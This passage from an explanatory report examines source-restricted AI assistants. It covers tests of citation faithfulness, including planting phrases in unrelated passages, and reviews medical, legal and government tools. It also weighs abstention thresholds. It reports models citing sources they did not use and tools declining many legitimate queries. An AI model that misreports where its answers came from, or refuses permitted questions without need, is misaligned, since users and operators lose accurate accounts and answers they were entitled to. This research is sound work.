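| Share of other facts replaced | Answer score (F1) | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.579 | 0.914 |
| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 |
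| 100% | 0.583 | 0.888 |

The citation score is the share of a model's cited facts that match a fact in the prompt. The unmatched share rose from 8.6% to 11.2%, but the answers were no worse, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would not notice the change.

Canedo attributes the fall to models citing irrelevant facts more often. However, his measure counts any fact that was in the prompt as a match, even an irrelevant one, so the fall more likely comes from facts the models misquoted or made up. He calls this measure "faithfulness", but it doesn't test citation faithfulness in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because a model can list a fact from the prompt without having used it. The fact may also not support the answer.

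In another experiment, Canedo told the models to list their evidence before answering rather than after. The citation score rose by 0.028 and the answer score fell by 0.021. Both changes are small, but they are another sign that better citations don't necessarily come with better answers.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

None of these scores shows whether a model used what it cited. Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to find out whether a model would cite a passage just because it contained the right words. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG, and a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google. The experiment had four steps:

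1. The model received a question and five Wikipedia passages, and wrote an answer with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the same question again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers checked whether the new answer cited the altered passage for that phrase.

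A reader can't learn which penguin is the biggest from an unrelated passage with the words "Emperor penguin" added at the end. If citations reflected where the answer came from, adding those words shouldn't change them as long as the answer stayed the same.

| Passage that received the phrase | Questions | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1,344 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 57% |
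| Already cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The 12% is 116 of the 936 cases in which the phrase reappeared in the second answer, and the other two percentages seem to have the same basis.

Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that answers often lack citation faithfulness, "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the highest of three rates in a test designed to provoke the failure, so it doesn't mean that 57% of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful. Nor does it mean that the model answered 57% of the questions from memory, since it may have found the answer in the right passage and then chosen a citation by matching words. The count would also include answers that cited both the original passage and the altered one.

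Testing one model is enough to show that post-rationalisation can happen, even in a model trained to give cited answers, but not how common it is in other models. Wallat and colleagues call for tests on more models and data.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompt required the model to answer using only the passages, end each sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

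The model might have cited the passage even without the planted words, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which it did so from the rate with the words added. For retrieved passages that the first answer hadn't cited, this control rate was zero, so the whole effect came from the planted words. The effect was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web text.

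These rates are far below 57%, but the tests differed. Khan and Bhuyan used another model and counted every case, including those in which the planted words didn't reappear. Their rule of one citation per sentence also meant the model had to drop the original passage to cite the altered one.

The result can depend heavily on how citations are counted. When Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere, compared with 100% without the planted words. When they counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the effect was 11% to 20%.

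Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The study could detect differences of about seven percentage points or more, and none of the agents was more faithful than the original by that much. One was 3.0 points worse on the web-text questions. This is unsurprising, because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words.

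Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of all these results. The passage does contain the words once the researchers have added them, so a model told to answer from its passages may be following that instruction when it cites the passage. Nobody has checked by hand how many of the flagged citations fit this reading.

### Answers from memory that still carry a link

The planting test examines how a model chooses its citation. Abbas and colleagues tested where the answer came from. As described earlier, they replaced a value in every passage, and some answers still gave the original.

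Answers from memory usually had citations too. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of them carried at least one, compared with 93% to 98% of the answers that followed the passages, so looking for missing citations would not reliably identify the answers from memory. When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, one model gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two passages in which the researchers had changed the date to 1866.

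The passages gave the correct date before the change, so the same citation would have passed any check of support. The edit made the citation incorrect, which exposed a possible failure of faithfulness. This isn't conclusive proof, because a model may have relied on the original passage but rejected the altered one as implausible.

An operator who copies this method has to change the value everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the measured rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 18.7% to 8.2%. They say such leaks are one reason earlier estimates may be too high.

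The same Qwen model usually followed the altered passage even when it could produce the original value without any passages, doing so in 191 of 220 such cases. It kept the original value in the other 13.2%, compared with 2.9% of the cases where it couldn't produce that value unaided.

This makes individual cases hard to detect. The best methods Abbas and colleagues tried compare the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, but these methods mostly measure what the model knows. At best, 45% of the answers they flagged had come from memory. If missing such an answer counts as three errors and a false alarm counts as one, flagging reduced the total by 32% for the largest Qwen model and by 0% to 7% for the other five models.

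### Whether faithfulness matters when the claim is supported

Faithfulness may not matter to someone who wants to check a single answer. If a current page gives the deadline as 30 days, it confirms the assistant's answer whether the model read the page first or found it afterwards. People often find a source after they already have the answer. An adviser who knows a rule by heart may look up the page only to show it to a client.

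Some tools deliberately find the evidence after the model has answered. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) trained small models to pick out the sentences in a text that support a finished answer. In their user study, seeing these sentences helped people verify answers faster and more accurately. Wallat and colleagues would still classify such citations as unfaithful by design, because they don't show how the model reached the answer.

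Agreement between a page and what a model learned in training can be reassuring because it gives the claim two sources. It is reassuring only if the model didn't learn the claim from a copy of the same page and would have reported a disagreement. A model that searches for a page to match its answer may ignore one that contradicts it.

This could mislead a claimant when the office's pages give conflicting deadlines. Suppose the model remembers 30 days from training, gives that answer, and cites the page with the same figure. The citation supports the answer, but a claimant who follows the link sees only the 30-day deadline and never learns that another page gives 21 days. A model that had worked from the pages might have noticed both deadlines.

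Faithfulness matters more to the operator, who needs to know what the assistant will do when a page changes. One of the main reasons to restrict a model to its documents is that staff can correct its answers by editing the documents. Even if staff check 1,000 answers and find that the linked page supports every one, the assistant may have answered some questions from memory and happened to match the pages. If the office then shortens a deadline from 30 days to 21, the assistant may keep answering 30 while linking to the page that now lists 21.

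Such lapses should be uncommon, since Abbas and colleagues found that models kept the old date less than 10% of the time when the change was small. The risk is probably lower for the office's own deadlines, which the model may never have learned, than for national rules that appear on many websites. A claimant could notice the contradiction by opening the link, but anyone who trusts the citation without checking it would miss the deadline. After changing a page, staff should ask the assistant questions affected by the change and check the answers against the new text, even if every earlier answer cited that page correctly.

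## What restricted tools do in medicine, law and public services

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the prompt and chose the documents. The tools that doctors, lawyers and the public use are harder to study, because their makers rarely publish the prompts and often don't allow automated testing. Evaluations can show how often these tools decline to answer, leave something out or get something wrong, but not how much of this the restriction causes.

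### How far two medical tools are confined to their sources

UpToDate is a reference work that doctors consult while treating patients. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, also sells an assistant, UpToDate Expert AI, that "draws exclusively" from UpToDate's own content, according to the company's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*. Executives quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* say the same. The company claims that closing the tool off from the wider web eliminates hallucination, but the model can still misread a page or draw on its training.

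In October 2025, UpToDate's user guide warned doctors that the assistant couldn't answer questions about drug doses, because it drew only on UpToDate's medical topics and not on Lexidrug, Wolters Kluwer's drug reference. The company has since added Lexidrug. Approving another source is also the remedy suggested earlier for claims that are true but unsupported. The guide also said the tool would not make care recommendations, so some refusals may come from that policy and not from a gap in the sources.

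OpenEvidence, a rival tool that is free for doctors, makes a looser promise. According to its website, its data comes from peer-reviewed studies in leading journals, and according to its app-store listing, every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature". Neither statement rules out the use of the model's own knowledge, since an answer could cite a study for its main claim and take the rest from training. UpToDate Expert AI is therefore the clearer example of source restriction, and results for OpenEvidence are better evidence about retrieval than about a strict sources-only rule.

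### More refusals and lower scores

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of both tools with three general-purpose models. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used three sets of questions:

- 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam
- 500 tasks from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI developed with physicians
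- 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, had typed into its internal version of GPT during their work

For the last set, 12 US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, because doctors see it routinely.

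| System | Exam questions, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Clinicians' queries, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

UpToDate Expert AI, the tool whose maker most clearly confines it to one collection, declined 19% of the clinicians' queries. Google AI Overview declined 6%, and the other four systems, including OpenEvidence, declined between 1% and 3%. Some of the queries UpToDate Expert AI declined may have concerned doses, because the researchers used it in November 2025 and February 2026, soon after the guide's warning.

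Those refusals could account for all of UpToDate's lower score. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate wrote would have averaged about 3.68, roughly level with the general models. If refusals averaged 2, the written answers would have averaged 3.44, still below the general models. Vishwanath and colleagues don't separate the scores for refusals from those for written answers, so a doctor can't tell from the 3.17 whether the tool wrote worse answers or just fewer of them. OpenEvidence rarely declined to answer, so its lower score needs another explanation. Its lowest mark was 2.84, for clarity. According to Dennstädt's news report *Medicine*, the physicians' comments on OpenEvidence and Google AI Overview also mentioned missing clinical content and safety-relevant omissions particularly often.

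The physicians flagged harmful content and hallucinations separately, and the rate of neither differed detectably between the six systems (p = 0.55 and p = 0.42). This is only weak evidence that the systems are equally safe, because with 100 queries each, the study could not have distinguished a system that gave one harmful answer from one that gave five. But the study also doesn't show that UpToDate's extra refusals prevented any errors.

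### Objections to the *Nature Medicine* study

The exam questions and HealthBench are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. One peer reviewer raised this objection, and another pointed out that OpenAI developed HealthBench and also makes one of the models tested. In the first draft, an OpenAI model also did the grading. The researchers replaced it with a panel of three models, but these were the same three general-purpose models being tested.

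The 100 clinicians' queries avoid most of these problems because they had never been public and people rated the responses. The researchers added them in response to the reviewers, and they are the best evidence in the study. Individual ratings were noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the raters were usually within one point of each other. Still, all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools on average.

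The queries may still have favoured the general models, because clinicians had written them for a version of GPT. The researchers also had to type every question into the clinical tools' websites by hand, but queried the general models through programming interfaces. Hidden prompts and formatting may have affected the results, and a reviewer objected that the comparison couldn't isolate the difference between clinical and general-purpose systems.

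The researchers switched on web search for the general models. Those models could use the web and their own knowledge, while UpToDate could use only one edited collection, so the study didn't compare documents with memory alone. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* also notes that the makers of the clinical tools don't publish the underlying models or training. UpToDate could have scored lower because of its source restriction, its collection, its search software or an older model.

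OpenEvidence went much further than the reviewers. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the company wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology. It alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing in-house tool, and the paper appeared after the company declined. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules and stood by the results. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others couldn't reproduce the work. The second complaint has some force, because the researchers published their scoring rubric and some sample queries, but not all the queries.

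### A second study with the opposite result

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the paper appeared. The group released its results less than two weeks later. Its study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. It compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search switched on. It did not include UpToDate Expert AI.

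The graders were 149 practising US physicians, each given questions from their own specialty. They saw two unlabelled answers side by side and, on each of five measures, chose the better one or called them equal. The main result is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
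| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also led on completeness, verifiability and source quality, where its margin was largest, at 38.8 points. It led on all five measures again on a separate set of HealthBench questions, but by smaller margins, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy.

These figures describe preferences, and a preference for one answer doesn't mean the other was wrong. Graders preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of their comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two equal in the other 40%. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which leaves little time to look anything up. In the main analysis, graders judged which answer had better sources and which was easier to verify, but they couldn't see the answers' citations. Sources named in the text of the answers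 may have guided them, and results were similar for a second group who did see the citations. Still, the score for source quality doesn't show whether the cited studies supported the claims.

Every system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may explain some of its poor result. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

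The company's role is the more serious objection. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who completed it. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey. Just over half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, though OpenEvidence also led, by less, among those without accounts. Feng and colleagues, who are not affiliated with the company, agreed the plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions make manipulation unlikely, but they can't correct for who chose to reply or which questions physicians take to OpenEvidence.

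In each study, doctors had originally written the questions for the kind of system that won. The queries from NYU Langone were short, Oermann told Palmer, and those from OpenEvidence were much longer. Doctors may also use the two kinds of tool for different jobs. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many doctors do the same, each result could be right for the questions its study used.

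Neither study isolates source restriction, because neither compared a strict prompt with a permissive one on the same model and documents.

### What medical tools leave out

A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), measured possible harm directly. Its test used 100 real consultations in which a general physician had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variations on them. Specialists rated how much harm would follow from taking or failing to take each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. In the July 2026 version, the researchers tested 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical tools that search medical literature: OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health.

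The clinical tools, which are built around documents, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the other models. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. The missing carbon monoxide warning in the earlier gas heater example would be an error of this kind. The test found no sign that tools built around documents are more prone to such errors.

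The clinical tools' hidden prompts may explain much of that. When the researchers added an instruction that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got slightly worse, probably because the clinical tools' makers had already tuned them for this kind of advice. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The test did not include UpToDate Expert AI, the most clearly restricted tool, because Wolters Kluwer had not given the researchers access to a programming interface.

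The researchers did include one comparison that helps to estimate the harm from refusals. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. If a tool declined 19% of cases, the share of NYU Langone queries that UpToDate declined, and the doctor then did nothing, the refusals alone would risk severe harm in about 7% of cases. That is more than the total for any of the four clinical tools. The true risk is lower because few doctors would stop there when they can search elsewhere or call a colleague.

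### Legal research tools

Lawyers need answers that cite real authorities, and the companies that own the largest legal databases have sold AI tools on that promise. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations in 2023. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* with about 200 legal questions, having published their study plan in advance. The first version covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that answers from a library of practical guides. Critics objected that the two weren't comparable, and on 30 May the researchers added Thomson Reuters' main research product (TaxProf Blog, *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*).

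Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

| Tool, as tested in 2024 | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | More than 60% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated in 43% of its responses, so the legal tools did reduce errors. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the first column only because it gave so few complete answers. Excluding incomplete responses, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's responses were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and at least 42% of Ask Practical Law AI's, so Ask Practical Law AI's high refusal rate had not made its other answers more trustworthy.

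Three of the errors show different ways a tool with good sources can fail. Westlaw's tool made up a provision in the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and added other false details. Strict grounding is meant to prevent the bankruptcy error, and could prevent the Ginsburg error if the tool found the decision and read it properly. It doesn't prevent the abortion law error, because *Casey* is a genuine source that no longer applies, like the benefits office's £84 page.

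These rates are more than two years old. The 2025 journal version of the study repeats the 17% to 33% range, but a commentary in beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the tests seem to cover older versions of the products. It also mentions *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The case shows that mistakes still reached a court, though one brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

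No published retest covers the same three tools. The closest is a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, described in LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). It compared three other legal systems, including Alexi, with ChatGPT and human lawyers, and found the AI systems at least as accurate as the lawyers. That suggests the field has improved since 2024, but it can't show whether Lexis and Westlaw have, or whether restricting a tool to legal sources still gives it much advantage over a general model.

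### Government assistants

The Government Digital Service published the findings of GOV.UK Chat's first trial in January 2024, more than two years before the assistant opened to app users. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but the team judged the answers less accurate than people expect from GOV.UK. The team also found a few hallucinations, even though the system answered from official pages.

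User satisfaction doesn't reliably measure accuracy here. The team found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. These users are unlikely to open the link, so they could rate a wrong answer highly in a survey. The trial tested an early version, so its results are not error rates for the assistant in today's app.

New York City's chatbot did worse. The city launched MyCity for business owners in October 2023, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. The following March, Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that businesses would break the law if they followed some of the chatbot's advice. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and shopkeepers they could refuse cash. Ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked whether landlords had to accept tenants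 who pay with housing vouchers. The chatbot told all ten no, although New York's law generally requires it.

Ten identical wrong answers suggest a consistent cause. Perhaps the search missed the city's rule and the model answered with what is true elsewhere. Landlords in many parts of the United States may refuse vouchers, and no federal law makes shops take cash, so a model answering from general knowledge could easily make both mistakes. This doesn't explain the answer about tips, because federal law also forbids employers from keeping them. Lecher's reporting didn't establish what the prompt told the model to do, so MyCity can't count as a failure of strict grounding. It does show that giving a chatbot official documents and an official name isn't enough to restrict it to those documents.

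The city kept the chatbot online after the report, with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that his administration planned to shut it down.

### How the errors differ between fields

The error rates in the three fields can't be compared directly because researchers counted different things. The legal study treated a citation that doesn't support its claim as a hallucination. *First, do NOHARM* did not assess citations, and a reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* study complained that it hadn't compared the quality of citations. Some of the gap between the legal tools' hallucination rates of 17% to 33% and the apparently rare hallucinations in medicine may therefore come from different definitions. Unsupported citations are common in medical answers when researchers check for them, as the previous section described.

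The kinds of error are easier to compare.

| Field | Where the answer is missing | Where the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | UpToDate Expert AI declined 19% of queries. Severe errors were mostly omissions. | Few flagged answers, and no detectable difference between tools |
| Law | Over 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses were incomplete. | Invented rules, overruled cases and citations that don't support the claim |
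| Public services | No published refusal rate for either assistant | MyCity contradicted the city's own laws. |

In both medicine and law, the tool that answered from the narrowest collection left the most questions without a complete answer. Two cases don't prove a rule, but this happened because a smaller collection contains fewer answers. Wolters Kluwer could fill the gap in dosing information because it already owned a drug reference. A public body often can't do the same, because another department or a local court may be responsible for the missing information.

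The consequences also depend on who receives the answer. A doctor who gets a refusal can consult another source, and a lawyer is supposed to read every case before citing it, although the *Farris* brief shows that this check can fail. A shopkeeper who asks the city's own chatbot about city law has little reason to look further. Public services therefore have the most to gain from preventing unsupported answers, but their users are also the least able to recover from a refusal that doesn't tell them where to go next.

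## When a looser rule does better than a strict one

A looser rule than source restriction would let an assistant make any claim that is likely enough to be true, whether or not a document supports it. The two rules usually allow the same claims. But the looser rule would also allow the explanation of a certified copy, which is very probably true although no document supports it, and would exclude the £84 allowance, which is in a document but out of date.

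### How sure the assistant should be

Let a right answer do *B* units of good and a wrong answer *C* units of harm, and let a refusal count as zero. If the answer is right with probability *p*, answering is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. This is more than zero when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This threshold comes from rearranging the earlier calculation and replacing *c* with *C*/*B*.

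The rule goes back to C.-K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should reject a case instead of guessing. Chow gave an error a penalty of 1 and a rejection a smaller penalty *k*, so the classifier should answer when its probability of being right is above 1 − *k*. Setting *k* to *B*/(*B* + *C*) gives the threshold above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. If *k* is 0.2, it should answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%.

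*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Inexact probabilities matter less for answers far from the threshold, but an assistant whose estimates of its own reliability are badly wrong will put many answers on the wrong side of it.

### A worked example

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 questions (all numbers here are invented). The office's pages cover 700 of them, and the assistant answers 95% of those correctly. The model would answer 70% of the other 300 correctly from its own knowledge. Among the 150 of these it is most confident about, it would get 90% right.

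| Rule | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 665 | 35 | 300 |
| Answer everything | 875 | 125 | 0 |
| Strict, plus the 150 surest | 800 | 50 | 150 |

Answering every question adds 210 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so it beats the strict rule if *C*/*B*, the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, is below 210/90, or about 2.33. Answering only the 150 questions the model is most confident about adds 135 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which raises the limit to 135/15, or 9.

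The limit of 2.33 makes answering everything look better than it is. The model would be wrong on half of the 150 questions it is least sure of, so answering them is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than a right answer does good. If *C*/*B* is between 1 and 9, the best of the three policies is to answer the 150 questions the model is surest of and refuse the rest.

Now suppose that some of the pages are superseded, and that this makes 70 of the 665 right answers wrong.

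| Rule | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 595 | 105 | 300 |
| Answer everything | 805 | 195 | 0 |
| Strict, plus the 150 surest | 730 | 120 | 150 |

The limits are still 2.33 and 9, because the same 70 errors appear under every rule. Outdated pages alone are therefore no reason to let a model fill gaps. They do make the strict rule look odd, since the answers it allows are now 85% right and the 150 it forbids are 90% right. If *C*/*B* is above 5.67, the strict assistant does more harm than good, and the office would do better to switch it off until staff have fixed the pages.

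Outdated pages become a reason to loosen the rule if the model may also overrule a page. Suppose it corrects 35 of the 70 outdated answers and wrongly overrules 10 correct pages. Each correction gains *B* + *C* and each new mistake loses the same amount, so whatever the values of *B* and *C*, overruling helps if it corrects more answers than it spoils and hurts if it corrects fewer. Combined with the 150 surest answers, overruling gives 755 right answers and 95 wrong ones. The strict rule produces fewer right answers and more wrong ones, so the looser rule is better in this case however harmful a wrong answer is.

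### Finding the answers the model is likely to have right

The figure of 9 depends on someone being able to pick out the 150 surest answers. The easiest way would be to tell the model the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instructing the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the threshold above with *B* = 1. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2.

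Small models barely respond to the confidence threshold in an instruction, but they respond strongly to its wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, with no documents. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found no significant change in how often models answered as the penalty for a mistake rose from 0.1 to 100, although at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

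Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, but not enough. Moon describes a case study in which four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would still have scored better by declining every question. A model that isn't given a threshold may also set a very low one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. That would be sensible only if a wrong answer did about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one did good. An office that only swaps its strict prompt for a permissive one will therefore probably get results closer to the "answer everything" row than to the last row.

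Training can give a model a confidence threshold for answering, but usually only one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting *λ* for a wrong one teaches a model to answer when its confidence is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). TruthRL, one method it describes, uses *λ* = 1, so its threshold is 50%. An office would want a much higher threshold for a question about losing a benefit than for one about the name of a form.

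Software can instead apply the threshold after the model has answered. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability.

| Threshold | Share of questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

This responds to the threshold as it should, but the gain over refusing everything was substantial only at 0.5 and was close to zero at 0.9. These were small models that got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when forced to answer, so a stronger model would have more to gain. The conversion also may not carry over to a different kind of question. When Moon fitted it to trivia questions and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, the system answered too often, and at 0.75 it did worse than refusing everything.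 The benefits office would make the same mistake if it checked the model's confidence on general questions and then relied on it for local ones.

Joren and colleagues' selective generation, mentioned earlier, adds evidence from the documents. It works in three steps:

1. A small rater model decides whether the retrieved text contains enough information for an answer.
2. The answering model estimates how likely its answer is to be right. For open models, Joren and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many queries would be expensive, they asked for the two likeliest answers with their probabilities.
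3. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) combines the two signals into one score, and the system declines when the score falls below a chosen cut-off.

The operator chooses the cut-off and can raise it for medical questions or lower it for creative work. Joren and colleagues report that adding the rater's verdict raised the share of given answers that were correct by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model. The largest gain was for Gemma 27B on the HotpotQA dataset. Adding the verdict brought no improvement on Musique, a harder dataset where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time.

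These gains are over a system that used confidence alone, so they don't measure the advantage of a looser rule over a strict one. They show that documents are useful evidence even when the rule doesn't require them. Joren and colleagues do argue against the strict version, in which the system declines whenever the rater finds the text insufficient, because models got 35% to 62% of those questions right. Whether the system should answer them depends on *C*/*B*, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. If all the other responses were wrong, answering would be better than declining only when *C*/*B* was below 0.54 at 35% accuracy, or below 1.63 at 62%. The true limits are higher because the models declined some of the questions instead of answering them wrongly.

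The rater reads long text in pieces and rates the whole text sufficient if any piece is. If the office's two review deadlines, 21 days and 30 days, appear in different pieces, each piece looks sufficient and the contradiction could go unnoticed.

### Letting the model overrule a document

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, gave the name "situated faithfulness" to the ability to answer correctly whether the supplied document is right or wrong. They measured it as

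*SF* = (accuracy with correct documents + accuracy with wrong documents)/2

GPT-4o scored 53.9% when the prompt only told it to use the document, compared with 70.8% when it had no document. The best method raised the score by 24.2 points. The methods that worked best for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini let the model weigh the document against its own knowledge. One had the model answer from memory, answer from the document, and then reason about which answer to believe.

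This measure gives correct and wrong documents equal weight, as if half the collection were wrong. An operator needs to know the share of wrong documents above which the method raises overall accuracy. The last column of the table gives this share for GPT-4o mini and the simplest method, a prompt that warned the model the document might be wrong and put the document after the question. The first three columns of figures give accuracy in per cent.

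| Question set | No document | Correct document, without and with warning | Wrong document, without and with warning | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.7 | 96.0, 96.3 | 12.3, 48.0 | None needed |
| RedditQA | 80.7 | 96.0, 91.5 | 12.5, 79.0 | 6% |
| NaturalQA | 62.0 | 88.7, 82.0 | 10.3, 50.0 | 14% |
| PopQA | 56.7 | 97.7, 97.0 | 11.0, 48.3 | 2% |
| FreshQA | 53.0 | 96.3, 93.7 | 2.3, 26.3 | 10% |
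| ClashEval | 20.0 | 85.3, 89.3 | 12.0, 25.3 | None needed |

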